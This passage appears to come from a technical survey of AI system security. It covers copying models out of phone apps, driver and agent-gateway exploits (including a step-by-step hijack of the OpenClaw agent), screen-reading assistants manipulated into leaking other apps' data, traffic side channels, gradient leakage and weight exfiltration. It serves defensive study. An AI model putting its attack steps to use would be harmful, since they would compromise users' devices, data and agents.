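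Weak password rules were thus only part of the problem, since the attackers found valid credentials rather than guessing them. Masked chips and encrypted weights would have made no difference, because the cameras accepted commands that appeared to come from Verkada's support staff. Afterwards, the company had to compare the firmware on every customer's device with the expected hashes, before and after restarting the whole fleet, and found no backdoors.

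## Terminal side: phones, computers and robots in users' hands

A phone's owner already has the device and can spend as long as they like trying to copy a model from it, whereas Verkada's attackers had to break in to reach other people's cameras. The owner can also be a victim, because the apps they install and the web pages they open run code on the same machine that holds their messages and passwords.

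### Copying a model out of an app

Copying a model takes up to three steps: finding its file, getting a readable version, and making the copy usable.

Anyone can unpack an Android app and look through its files. *SoK*, a review by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes tools that find AI models by searching for typical file extensions, such as `.tflite`, or for telltale words inside files. Renaming a model file gives little protection, because its contents still follow a known format. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) identified a Google model from the letters TFL3 near the start of its file, which mark the TensorFlow Lite format. The model belongs to SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity so that Google Messages can blur the picture.

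Google had left that file unencrypted. Encryption would have stopped a simple search, but an app has to decrypt its model before running it, which puts a readable copy in memory. An attacker with privileged access on their own phone can run the app there and use a tool such as Frida to intercept the function that loads the model. Guyomard and colleagues note that most inference engines are open source, so this function is fairly easy to find.

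The copy may still be in an inconvenient form. SafetyCore's model, like many on phones, stores its weights as 8-bit integers. The attacker can recover approximate weights with a formula whose two constants come with the model:

weight ≈ scale × (stored integer − zero point)

Guyomard and colleagues used an existing tool to turn the model's stored integers back into decimal values and convert the model to PyTorch. For example, with a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, a stored 35 becomes (35 − 10) × 0.02 = 0.5. They then fed the model pictures to work out what it did. It took a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returned four scores, some of which rose above 0.5 for explicit images.

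With this copy, they could calculate small changes to a picture's pixels that would get it past the filter, or make the filter blur a harmless picture. As with a captured drone, images that fool one phone's copy should also fool the same model on other phones. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, found that about a third of the published attacks they reviewed used inputs that fool a model, but none of the defence papers addressed such attacks. Half of the defences were meant to prevent theft.

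A thief who only wants to use the model can skip the conversion and run the original file in another app, though it is hard to prepare the input exactly as the first app did. Huang and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that finds the relevant code in an app and reuses it along with the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it succeeded in 1,250 of 1,511 cases.

### How many models are unprotected

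*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large survey of how apps protect their models. It searched 46,753 Android apps and treated a model as encrypted if its bytes looked almost perfectly random. The review *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the search on about 210,000 apps. The newest count, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), covers the models built into Apple's operating systems rather than those in third-party apps.

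| Source | What it counted | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 Android apps with models | 602 (41%) |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 models in Android apps | 49% |
| Nayan and colleagues, counting identical models once | About 3,000 models | 34% |
| Agyemang and colleagues | 1,137 model files, mostly from Apple system software | 368 (32%) |

These figures count different things, so they don't show a trend. They are also a poor measure of how much valuable property is exposed. In the survey by Nayan and colleagues, models that appeared in several apps were more often unprotected, perhaps because many were public models that didn't need protection.

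There is less evidence about how well encryption works. Sun and colleagues reported extracting models from 66% of the apps that encrypted them, though their conference slides describe this as two-thirds of the apps they *analysed*. The 18 models they extracted appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models. Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models and got no complete copies. Some apps wouldn't run under the tool, while others required a foreign phone number or a local bank account before they would use the model. These obstacles are harder to overcome for researchers surveying many apps than for a thief who wants one bank's model and can open an account there.

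Encryption is still worth using because it adds little delay. A Pixel 6 phone took 0.02 seconds to decrypt a one-megabyte file. But developers have no easy way to add stronger protection. Of the 12 companies that Sun and colleagues contacted, five replied. Two had been unaware of the leak or its impact, and two knew about the impact but had no good solution.

*TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes running language models inside TrustZone, Arm's TEE, so that even an owner who has removed the phone's restrictions (a "jailbreak") can't read the weights. The test model had 8 billion weights of one byte each, so they take up about 8 gigabytes of memory that the phone's other apps also need.

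### Apple's built-in models

Agyemang and colleagues got most of their files from firmware that Apple distributes publicly, so copying these models didn't require breaking into a phone. Their count of exposed files may be somewhat high. They looked for data that resembled ordinary decimal numbers, and in 43 of the 281 blocks they found, every number sampled was the same. Excluding those blocks reduces the exposed data from about 370 to 177 megabytes.

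The researchers also edited 16 bytes in the weight file of a model that predicts the user's interactions, which reversed its output for seven of eight test inputs. They saw no sign that the system checked the file before using it. However, Apple seals the part of storage that holds these models and checks the seal when the phone starts. The researchers could make the change only on a jailbroken virtual device, where they suspended the seal.

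The researchers didn't report this weakness to Apple, but they did report three others, including a built-in hand-gesture model that crashes any app that tries to load it. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none of the weaknesses crossed a security boundary. The researchers agreed with that judgment about the crash. The same answer seems reasonable for the edited weights, because someone who can suspend the seal already controls the phone and has more direct ways to harm its user.

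### Graphics drivers that every app can reach

A malicious app starts with much less power than a phone's owner. One way to gain more is through the GPU's driver.

Part of this driver runs in the kernel because it controls which areas of the phone's memory the GPU may use. Ordinary apps and web browsers need graphics, so the driver also has to accept their requests to reserve and share memory and to run programs on the GPU. A mistake in handling one of these requests can give an app with few permissions a way into the kernel, the most privileged software on the phone. An NPU driver does a similar job and probably carries a similar risk, though the attacks below used GPU drivers.

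GCVE's *CVE-2025-27038* (2025) records a flaw in the driver for Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs, which attackers could reach through the Chrome browser. It is a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. If an attacker gets data into the released memory, the program may treat that data as its own. The record appeared in June 2025, and within three days CISA marked the flaw as actively exploited.

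Attackers were still using the Snapdragon GPU driver flaw more than a year later. *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones* (Sharma, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Sekoia links to APT29, a group tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Between 27 August and 3 September, the attackers controlled a Ukrainian web analytics service used by thousands of sites. A script on an infected page identified the visitor's device and sent a matching exploit. On Android, the attack first ran code inside Chrome's sandbox, which is meant to confine a web page, and then used the driver flaw to escape. The attackers copied browser cookies, saved logins, browsing history and Wi-Fi passwords.

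Opening the page was enough to trigger the attack, but only on an out-of-date phone, since patches for both flaws already existed. Updating Chrome from the app store would have blocked the first stage. The driver's fix came separately, in the phone's monthly security updates, which many older phones no longer receive.

Another Qualcomm graphics flaw, CVE-2026-21385, came from a small mistake. The driver stored a memory-alignment value as a signed number, whose top bit marks whether it is negative. During a later calculation, copies of that bit could fill the upper part of a larger number and make the result wrong. CyberInsider reports that the fix changed the value's type to unsigned, and that a malicious app with limited privileges could have used the error to corrupt memory. The flaw affected 234 chipsets. CyberScoop's *Google addresses actively exploited Qualcomm zero-day* quotes Google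 as warning of possible "limited, targeted exploitation".

### Web pages that connect to local programs

A web page may be able to attack a personal computer without exploiting a driver flaw if an AI program there accepts the page's commands. Listening only on localhost, as Ollama does by default, doesn't block requests from the user's own browser, which runs scripts from every site the user visits.

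Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's replies, but this rule doesn't cover WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections between a page and a server. The browser sends the server the address of the page's site in a field called Origin, and the server must refuse unfamiliar sites itself. According to Oasis Security (2026), pages could open WebSockets to localhost without any warning in Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox in early 2026, while Safari blocked them.

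Oasis used this to take over OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects language models to a user's files, browser and other programs. At its centre is a gateway, a local server that manages logins and passes on commands. The Hacker News (2026) describes the attack, named ClawJacked, on a developer who had kept the gateway on localhost and set a password. OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) appears to record the same flaw. The attack went roughly like this:

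1. The developer opens a malicious page, whose script connects to the gateway through a WebSocket.
2. The gateway's check on the page's origin fails to stop the connection.
3. The script guesses passwords. The gateway would normally slow down repeated guesses, but the script can get around this limit on localhost. At 100 guesses a second, for example, it could try 10,000 common passwords in under two minutes.
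4. After a correct guess, the script has an operator's access to the agent.

Security Affairs' *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* explains that the computers and phones connected to a gateway can run system commands, so an attacker may gain control of more than one device. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25.

A proper origin check would have stopped this attack at step 2, because a page's script can't change what the browser puts in the Origin field. But a program outside the browser can write anything there, so the gateway also needs a login. That login should limit guesses from every address, including localhost, and a long random key is much safer than a password someone has to remember.

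The key also has to stay secret. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in OpenClaw's control page, which accepted the gateway's address from a web link and automatically sent the user's stored login token there. An attacker could put their own server's address in the link, collect the token and use it to change the agent's safety settings and run commands. The attack worked even if the gateway listened only on localhost, because the victim's browser made the connection. The control page should have checked the address before sending the token.

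### Assistants that read the screen and act

Phones normally isolate apps from each other, so a game can't read a banking app's files or press its buttons. An assistant that orders a taxi to an address in a message needs permission to see what other apps display and to enter taps and text in them. Each permission is powerful, and together they give the assistant almost as much access as a person holding the unlocked phone.

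An attacker who takes over such an assistant could read private messages and one-time login codes as they appear, and then use the codes in another app. The attacker wouldn't need to break the isolation between the apps, because the user has already given the assistant permission to work across them. Encrypting each app's stored files wouldn't help, since the assistant reads the information after the app has decrypted it for the screen.

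A malicious app may not need to take over the assistant if it can get the assistant to fetch data for it. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) tested this on Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS with five language models. The attacks obtained the data in 13,835 of 14,650 trials, or 94%, with little difference between the three systems. Two attack types targeted data that isolation should have kept inside one app, and succeeded in 466 and 450 of 500 trials.

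These were staged attacks, so the figures don't show how often this happens to ordinary users. They do suggest that choosing a better model is not enough, since even the most resistant one, Gemini 3.7 Flash, leaked the data more than 80% of the time in each of the three types of attack. The operating system could limit the damage by giving the assistant access only to the apps a task needs, withdrawing that access afterwards, and asking the user before data moves from one app to another. The taxi assistant would then have no access to the bank. But frequent questions would make the assistant slower and more annoying, and people may start approving requests without reading them.

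### Unitree's robots

A household robot adds motors, cameras and microphones to the things an attacker can control. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1 as affected.

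The owner uses Bluetooth to give the robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* identifies three weaknesses in this process: encryption keys written into the software, a weak check on who was connecting, and unsafe handling of commands. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the last of these meant that an attacker within Bluetooth range could put a command in the Wi-Fi settings and gain root access when the robot's Wi-Fi service restarted and ran it. The researchers warned that an infected robot could look for others nearby and infect them in the same way.

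On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). But in August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to get root access to the G1 EDU, one starting over Bluetooth. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any firmware release fixed either flaw, though Unitree had repaired a related check on whether a cloud account owned a robot.

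NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that an attacker could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates, alter an update and get a robot to accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every product the company sold in February 2026, although nobody had publicly shown how to install an altered update without the owner noticing. Digital signatures would protect updates better, because a robot can check a signature without holding the secret key needed to create one.

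### Is a model on the device more private?

Running the model on the device helps protect the user's privacy, because a photo or message doesn't have to cross a network or reach a company whose staff might read it. A break-in at a cloud provider can expose thousands of customers, while a stolen phone usually exposes one person and their contacts. Tsiatsikas and colleagues add that the law often restricts sending medical and financial data to outside servers, which makes local models attractive to hospitals and banks.

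Professionals maintain cloud machines and can repair a flaw for every customer in a day, whereas APT29 was still finding phones worth attacking more than a year after the driver flaw became public. This advantage is limited, because spyware on a phone can copy a question before it reaches any model, including one in the cloud.

Putting a model on users' devices can increase the privacy risk to the people whose data trained it. Nayan and colleagues point out that an attacker with a copy of the weights can more easily test whether a particular person's records were in the training data. If a model was trained on patients' scans, keeping it in the cloud may protect those patients better, even though new patients would have to send their scans to a server.

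On a well-maintained phone, a local model is usually more private than a cloud model, but this depends on what the rest of the app does. An app can analyse a photo on the phone and still upload it for backup, and an agent installed on a laptop may send everything it reads to a model in the cloud.

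## Transmission: what leaks from and through the network

When an app sends a question to a model in the cloud, it normally encrypts the connection with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also protects most web pages. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider then can't read the question or the answer, or change either without the app detecting it. About 40% of the exposed AI services found in 2025 used plain HTTP, which provides neither protection.

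They can still see which server the phone is talking to, and the size, time and direction of every message. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain, TLS adds only a small constant amount to each piece of data:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that such leaks come from building systems to be efficient, not from defects in the encryption algorithm. TLS could hide message lengths by padding every message to the same size, but most of the traffic would then be filler.

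### How a streamed answer reveals its tokens

For most web pages, an observer learns only roughly how much data the page contains. A streamed answer reveals more because the server may send each token in its own message.

Suppose the nurse's assistant answers "Your rash may be an allergy". Each letter takes one byte, each token after the first includes the space before it, and the message format and encryption together add 150 bytes.

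| Token | Length in bytes | Size on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Your | 4 | 154 |
| rash | 5 | 155 |
| may | 4 | 154 |
| be | 3 | 153 |
| an | 3 | 153 |
| allergy | 8 | 158 |

An observer can find the constant by using the same service, then subtract it to get the lengths 4, 5, 4, 3, 3, 8. These also fit "This book was on my shelves", so the lengths alone don't identify the sentence.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to choose between the possibilities. The researchers trained it to turn sequences of lengths into sentences in the target assistant's style, and gave it text from other sentences of the answer as context. They reconstructed 29% of responses from ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot and inferred the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which summarises this research, gives 27% and 53%. A reconstruction didn't have to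 match word for word. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which cites this work for its criterion, requires at least 50% similarity in meaning.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and AI services, responded by adding text of random length to each message. Other companies already sent several tokens in each message, usually to reduce the number of messages, which also made the attack much harder.

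### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, two Microsoft researchers, tried to identify a conversation's topic without reconstructing any of its text. An observer looking for people discussing a banned subject doesn't need their exact words.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the target topic and used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that had not been used in training.

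The score combines the share of target conversations that a classifier detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Message sizes alone were usually enough. Google's Gemini models scored 82–84% and Amazon's Nova models 71–78%.

In real traffic, few people ask about money laundering, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an observer could find 5–20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one.

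This projection is weaker than it sounds because the test was small. McDonald and Bar Or's figures for the less exposed models fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions. At that size, one false alarm is enough to cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to 10.5%, even when the classifier finds half the relevant conversations. A test with no false alarms in 2,340 questions can't establish that there would be none in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the projection conservatively, though they expect attackers with more data to do better. The test does show that the topic leaks, but how useful this would be for mass surveillance is much less certain.

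### Padding, batching and delay

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, with these results for GPT-4o mini, a model for which the defences worked less well than for most others:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of random length in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat larger messages |
| Five tokens in each message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Words appear in larger groups |
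| Fake messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Random padding disguises the length of individual tokens but not their timing, and its effect averages out over a long answer. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted it after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem. They think the attack probably no longer poses a practical risk to services with this padding. That may be true for someone searching millions of conversations for a rare topic, but an observer who already suspects one person and can watch that person for months needs much less certainty about each conversation.

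Batching looked better in simulations with other models, where sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But the attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen services, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time. Larger groups hide more but make the answer arrive in bursts. At 50 tokens a second, a group of five arrives every tenth of a second, which few readers would notice, while a group of 50 arrives once a second.

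*Where the Savings Go* (2026) tested random delays as a defence against cache timing leaks between customers. It found that the delays had to average 9 to 16 times the timing difference they were meant to hide, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. Sending messages of equal size at a fixed rate, with filler when there is no data to send, is more reliable. Even then, an observer can see when the answer ends unless the server keeps sending filler afterwards.

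### Whole conversations and groups of agents

Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of setting up an AI application and found full defences in only one. Large vendors can pad their own chat pages, but a small company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model often can't change the format the answers arrive in.

Their attack, NetEcho, tries to recover the user's question as well as the answer:

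1. The attacker uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations with their traffic.
2. A classifier guesses the topic of the victim's conversation, and the attacker looks up recorded conversations on that topic with similar traffic.
3. A language model writes an answer that resembles these examples and fits the victim's message lengths.
4. A second model guesses which question would have led to that answer. The attacker repeats the process to improve both guesses.

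NetEcho recovered 65% of the content of responses and 80% of the content of prompts in medical conversations. In legal conversations, it recovered 80% of responses and 55% of prompts. This is a large advance on the 2024 attack, but the attacker has to know which application the victim uses and what people typically ask it. A medical questionnaire that produces similar conversations every day is therefore an easier target than a general chatbot. The attacker also has no direct way to tell a correct reconstruction from one that is fluent but wrong.

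AI agents, which call models repeatedly to carry out a task, leave longer patterns. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a system, AgentPrint, that scored 0.866 out of 1 at identifying which agent had produced a recording. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models and about 2,800 tasks that groups of agents carried out together. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and which of six types of prompt was used 76.7% of the time. It identified which of ten types of task the agents were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy.

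These figures would probably be lower for a public service. The researchers ran the models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose among models and categories it had seen in training. They also used just ten prompts per category, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those prompts rather than the category. The agent result should still concern companies, because someone watching the network might learn that a law firm's agents are analysing a contract, and could recognise the type of task even from one agent's traffic.

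### Why a gradient can contain the training data

In all these attacks, the observer is outside the encrypted connection. Some systems send data to a recipient who can decrypt it but isn't supposed to learn what it was derived from.

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital runs the current model on its own records and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. It sends only the gradient to a central server, which combines the gradients from all the hospitals and uses them to update the model.

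For a simple layer, the gradient can reveal the record exactly. A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by the weights *W* and adds the biases *b*:

*z* = *Wx* + *b*

Let *L* be the error. Increasing the weight *W*ᵢⱼ by a tiny amount changes the output *z*ᵢ by *x*ⱼ times that amount, while increasing the bias *b*ᵢ changes *z*ᵢ by exactly that amount. Therefore

∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ = (∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ) *x*ⱼ  and  ∂*L*/∂*b*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ

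Putting these together for the whole layer gives

∂*L*/∂*W* = (∂*L*/∂*b*) *x*ᵀ

Each row of the weight gradient is therefore the input multiplied by a number that the server also receives. If that number isn't zero, dividing the row by it recovers the input.

Take a layer with one output, weights (0.01, 0.02, 0.3) and a bias of 0. The input is a patient aged 62 with a temperature of 38 °C who smokes, so *x* = (62, 38, 1). The output is 0.62 + 0.76 + 0.3 = 1.68. If the right answer is 1 and the error is ½(*z* − 1)², then ∂*L*/∂*z* = 0.68. The hospital sends

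- ∂*L*/∂*b* = 0.68
- ∂*L*/∂*W* = (42.16, 25.84, 0.68)

The server divides the second line by the first and gets (62, 38, 1), without needing the right answer. If the layer had no bias, the server would still get the ratios between the three values, and one known value would give it the other two.

This method recovers an exact copy of the record from linear layers that receive it directly. For other layers, the attacker usually has to search for an input that would produce the same gradient, which takes longer and may give only an approximate copy.

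### What batching and secure aggregation change

Hospitals normally calculate a gradient over a batch of records, which mixes them. A second patient in the batch is 40, has a temperature of 37 °C and doesn't smoke. The right answer for this patient is also 1, but the output is 1.14, so ∂*L*/∂*z* = 0.14. The combined gradients for the two patients are 0.82 for the bias and (47.76, 31.02, 0.68) for the weights. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives about (58.2, 37.8, 0.83), which describes neither patient.

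Mixing records in a batch doesn't always protect them. In a layer followed by ReLU, some neurons output zero for all but one record. The other records contribute nothing to those neurons' gradients, so dividing such a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that one record exactly. A dishonest server can make this more likely, because it chooses the weights it sends to the hospitals.

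Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any one hospital's gradient. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts from its own. With a secret of 3.10, the hospital whose bias gradient is 0.68 sends 3.78, and the one with 0.14 sends −2.96. The server adds them and gets 0.82, the correct total. In practice, hospitals do this for every number in the gradient. They also need a way to remove a leftover secret when one of them disconnects partway through.

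The total can still leak records because it's the gradient of one large batch, so a neuron that responds to a single record exposes that record as before. If the server controls every participant except one, it can subtract their contributions from the total to get the last hospital's gradient. Hospitals can add random noise that doesn't cancel out, which protects individual patients better but makes the model less accurate.

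### Intermediate values from a phone

In split inference, a phone runs only a model's first layers and sends the server the intermediate numbers, called activations, instead of the user's text. A model that represents each token with 4,096 two-byte numbers sends about 8 kilobytes per token, roughly 1,800 times as much as the text.

Only numbers leave the phone, but a server that knows the phone's layers can often recover the text from them. In most language models, the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can run every possible first token through the same layers and see which one produces the values it received. It then keeps that token and tries every possible second one.

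With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing a 20-token question one token at a time takes at most 20 × 50,000, or a million, trials. Guessing the whole question at once could take 50,000²⁰. The company running the server usually supplied the app, so it knows the layers.

Rounding the activations or adding noise makes the match less certain but gives the rest of the model less accurate inputs. Running more layers on the phone makes each trial take more computation but doesn't change the number of trials. Split inference can still save computing time in the data centre. TLS keeps eavesdroppers from seeing the activations, but the company still receives them, so a user who doesn't trust it with the text shouldn't trust it with unprotected activations either.

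### Links inside a cluster

Activations also travel between the GPUs running a large model, often without encryption. So does the KV cache when prefill and decode run on separate machines. For the earlier 80-layer model, the cache for a 10,000-token conversation is 3.3 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link transfers it in about 0.07 seconds, but encrypting it first on ordinary processors at 5 gigabytes a second would take another 0.66 seconds.

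Fast clusters also let network cards read and write another machine's memory directly, without involving the processor that would normally run TLS. Operators therefore tend to leave these links unencrypted and rely on keeping outsiders off the network. An intruder on the network may be able to copy the cache and recover the prompt with the same token-by-token search, because its keys and values also depend only on the text so far. During training, an intruder who can alter gradients may be able to change what the model learns.

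Hardware that encrypts data as it passes through can avoid much of the delay. The performance losses measured for large models in Nvidia's confidential mode are acceptable for medical or legal prompts. For less sensitive work, an operator might reasonably leave the data unencrypted, as long as the machines still authenticate each other.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An attacker who has reached a model's weights still has to get them out, and large models take time to copy. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so

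time in seconds = 8,000,000,000,000 / (bits per second)

The attacker can shorten the transfer by storing the weights less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with some loss in the model's quality.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | One terabyte | Reduced to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 33 minutes |
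| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

A low limit is practical because answers are much smaller than model weights. McDonald and Bar Or estimate about 4.5 characters per token. With the earlier example's 150 bytes of overhead per token, a group of servers that produces 10,000 tokens a second needs about 12 megabits a second. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take seven and a half days, even if the attacker used all the bandwidth and blocked every legitimate answer.

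The limit has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines that hold the weights. If 100 servers each have a limit of 10 megabits per second, an attacker who controls them all can send a different part from each and finish in a little over two hours. Backups and transfers to new data centres need far more capacity, so the operator has to provide a separate, closely supervised route for them. Some privacy defences add fake messages that double or triple the traffic. These would force the operator to raise the limit, and an attacker could then extract the terabyte in two and a half to four days.

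A limit only slows the theft down, so someone still has to notice the unusual traffic within those days. It also doesn't affect an employee who carries out a disk.

### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a way to decrypt it exists. At the start of a TLS connection, the app and the server use public-key cryptography, such as RSA or elliptic curves, to agree on a secret. They then use this secret to encrypt the conversation with a faster, symmetric cipher. Because the recording includes the opening messages, an attacker who later solves the mathematical problem that protects the secret can recover it and decrypt the conversation.

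Upgrading the server doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded. This matters for AI services because people tell them about illnesses and legal problems that stay sensitive for decades. The weights of a commercial model probably lose most of their value within a few years, unless they reveal something about the training data.

For a long time, the main concern was that a future quantum computer could break existing cryptography. NIST has therefore standardised post-quantum algorithms based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. ML-KEM is used to agree on shared secrets, and ML-DSA is used for signatures. In late 2026, AI systems found new attacks on both the old cryptography and the mathematics behind these replacements.

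Anthropic released its lattice results on 30 November. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers describes the main result as a quantum attack on certain lattice problems that needs computation that grows much more slowly than expected as the problems get larger. At the sizes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. For ordinary computers, Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system. The panel expects the quantum attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would prolong the use of systems that are easier for a quantum computer to break. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the move.

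The second set of discoveries is more pressing because it affects cryptography in use now. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had reported weaknesses in some current systems, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding the methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

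Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice results. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. The agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadline wasn't optional. About 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

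Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA tells organisations to look specifically for them and accepts RSA and a larger curve as temporary substitutes. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who was briefed on the discovery, as telling people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Operators should plan for Prince's broader version, since both lead to the same replacement and wrongly trusting RSA could do serious harm.

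The first step is to change how connections agree on secret keys, because each day of delay adds to the recorded traffic that an attacker may later decrypt. Valsorda recommends a hybrid that combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so that an attacker must break both. The panel also encourages hybrids, as a precaution against further progress in attacking lattices. An AI service should upgrade the hospital's link to the cloud and any connection that carries training records before traffic that will be worthless in a week.

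An attacker who later breaks a signature scheme could sign a false model or update that machines still accept, although this wouldn't decrypt recorded conversations. A cloud operator can replace certificates and software fairly quickly, but an edge device may need new hardware if its processor permanently stores the hash of an old certificate or its start-up code can check only one kind of signature.

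## Availability: how AI services stop and recover

An edge device that needs new hardware is out of service until somebody replaces it. Availability is the share of time that a system works:

availability = working time / total time

An availability of 99% allows nearly 88 hours of downtime a year, and 99.9% allows almost nine. The figure doesn't distinguish between long and short failures. A service that stops for ten seconds every hour and one that stops for a day once a year both have an availability of 99.7%.

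### Many machines and spare machines

If a job needs *n* machines at once, and each one independently works for a share *a* of the time, all of them are working for a share *a*ⁿ. With machines that each work 99.9% of the time:

| Machines needed at once | Share of time that all are working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |

Fallbacks have the opposite effect, because the service stops only when the main system and every fallback are down together. If each of them works 99% of the time:

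| Arrangement | Share of time that nothing works | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main system alone | 1% | 88 hours |
| One independent fallback | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two independent fallbacks | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |

These gains require the systems to fail independently. If all three use the same login server, and it is down 0.1% of the time, downtime is at least 8.7 hours a year, however many fallbacks there are. An operator with one fallback will usually gain more from removing a shared weakness like this than from adding a second fallback.

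### Meta's Llama 3 training run

Training on a large cluster comes close to the worst case in the first table, because the GPUs work in step and one failure can stop all of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained a model with 405 billion weights. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU problems accounted for 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions, while CPUs accounted for two interruptions.

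That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovering from such failures, gives a mean time to failure of 2.7 hours, which seems to include the planned stops. The individual GPUs were fairly reliable. With 16,384 of them in the cluster, the rate is one unexpected interruption per GPU in almost six years.

How often training is interrupted depends on more than cluster size. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that OPT, an earlier Meta model, had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on only 992 GPUs. That is about six times the Llama 3 rate per GPU-hour.

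Despite the failures, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automated tools handled the other failures. Meta also upgraded firmware and the Linux kernel during the run, so a long training job is not a good reason to leave machines unpatched.

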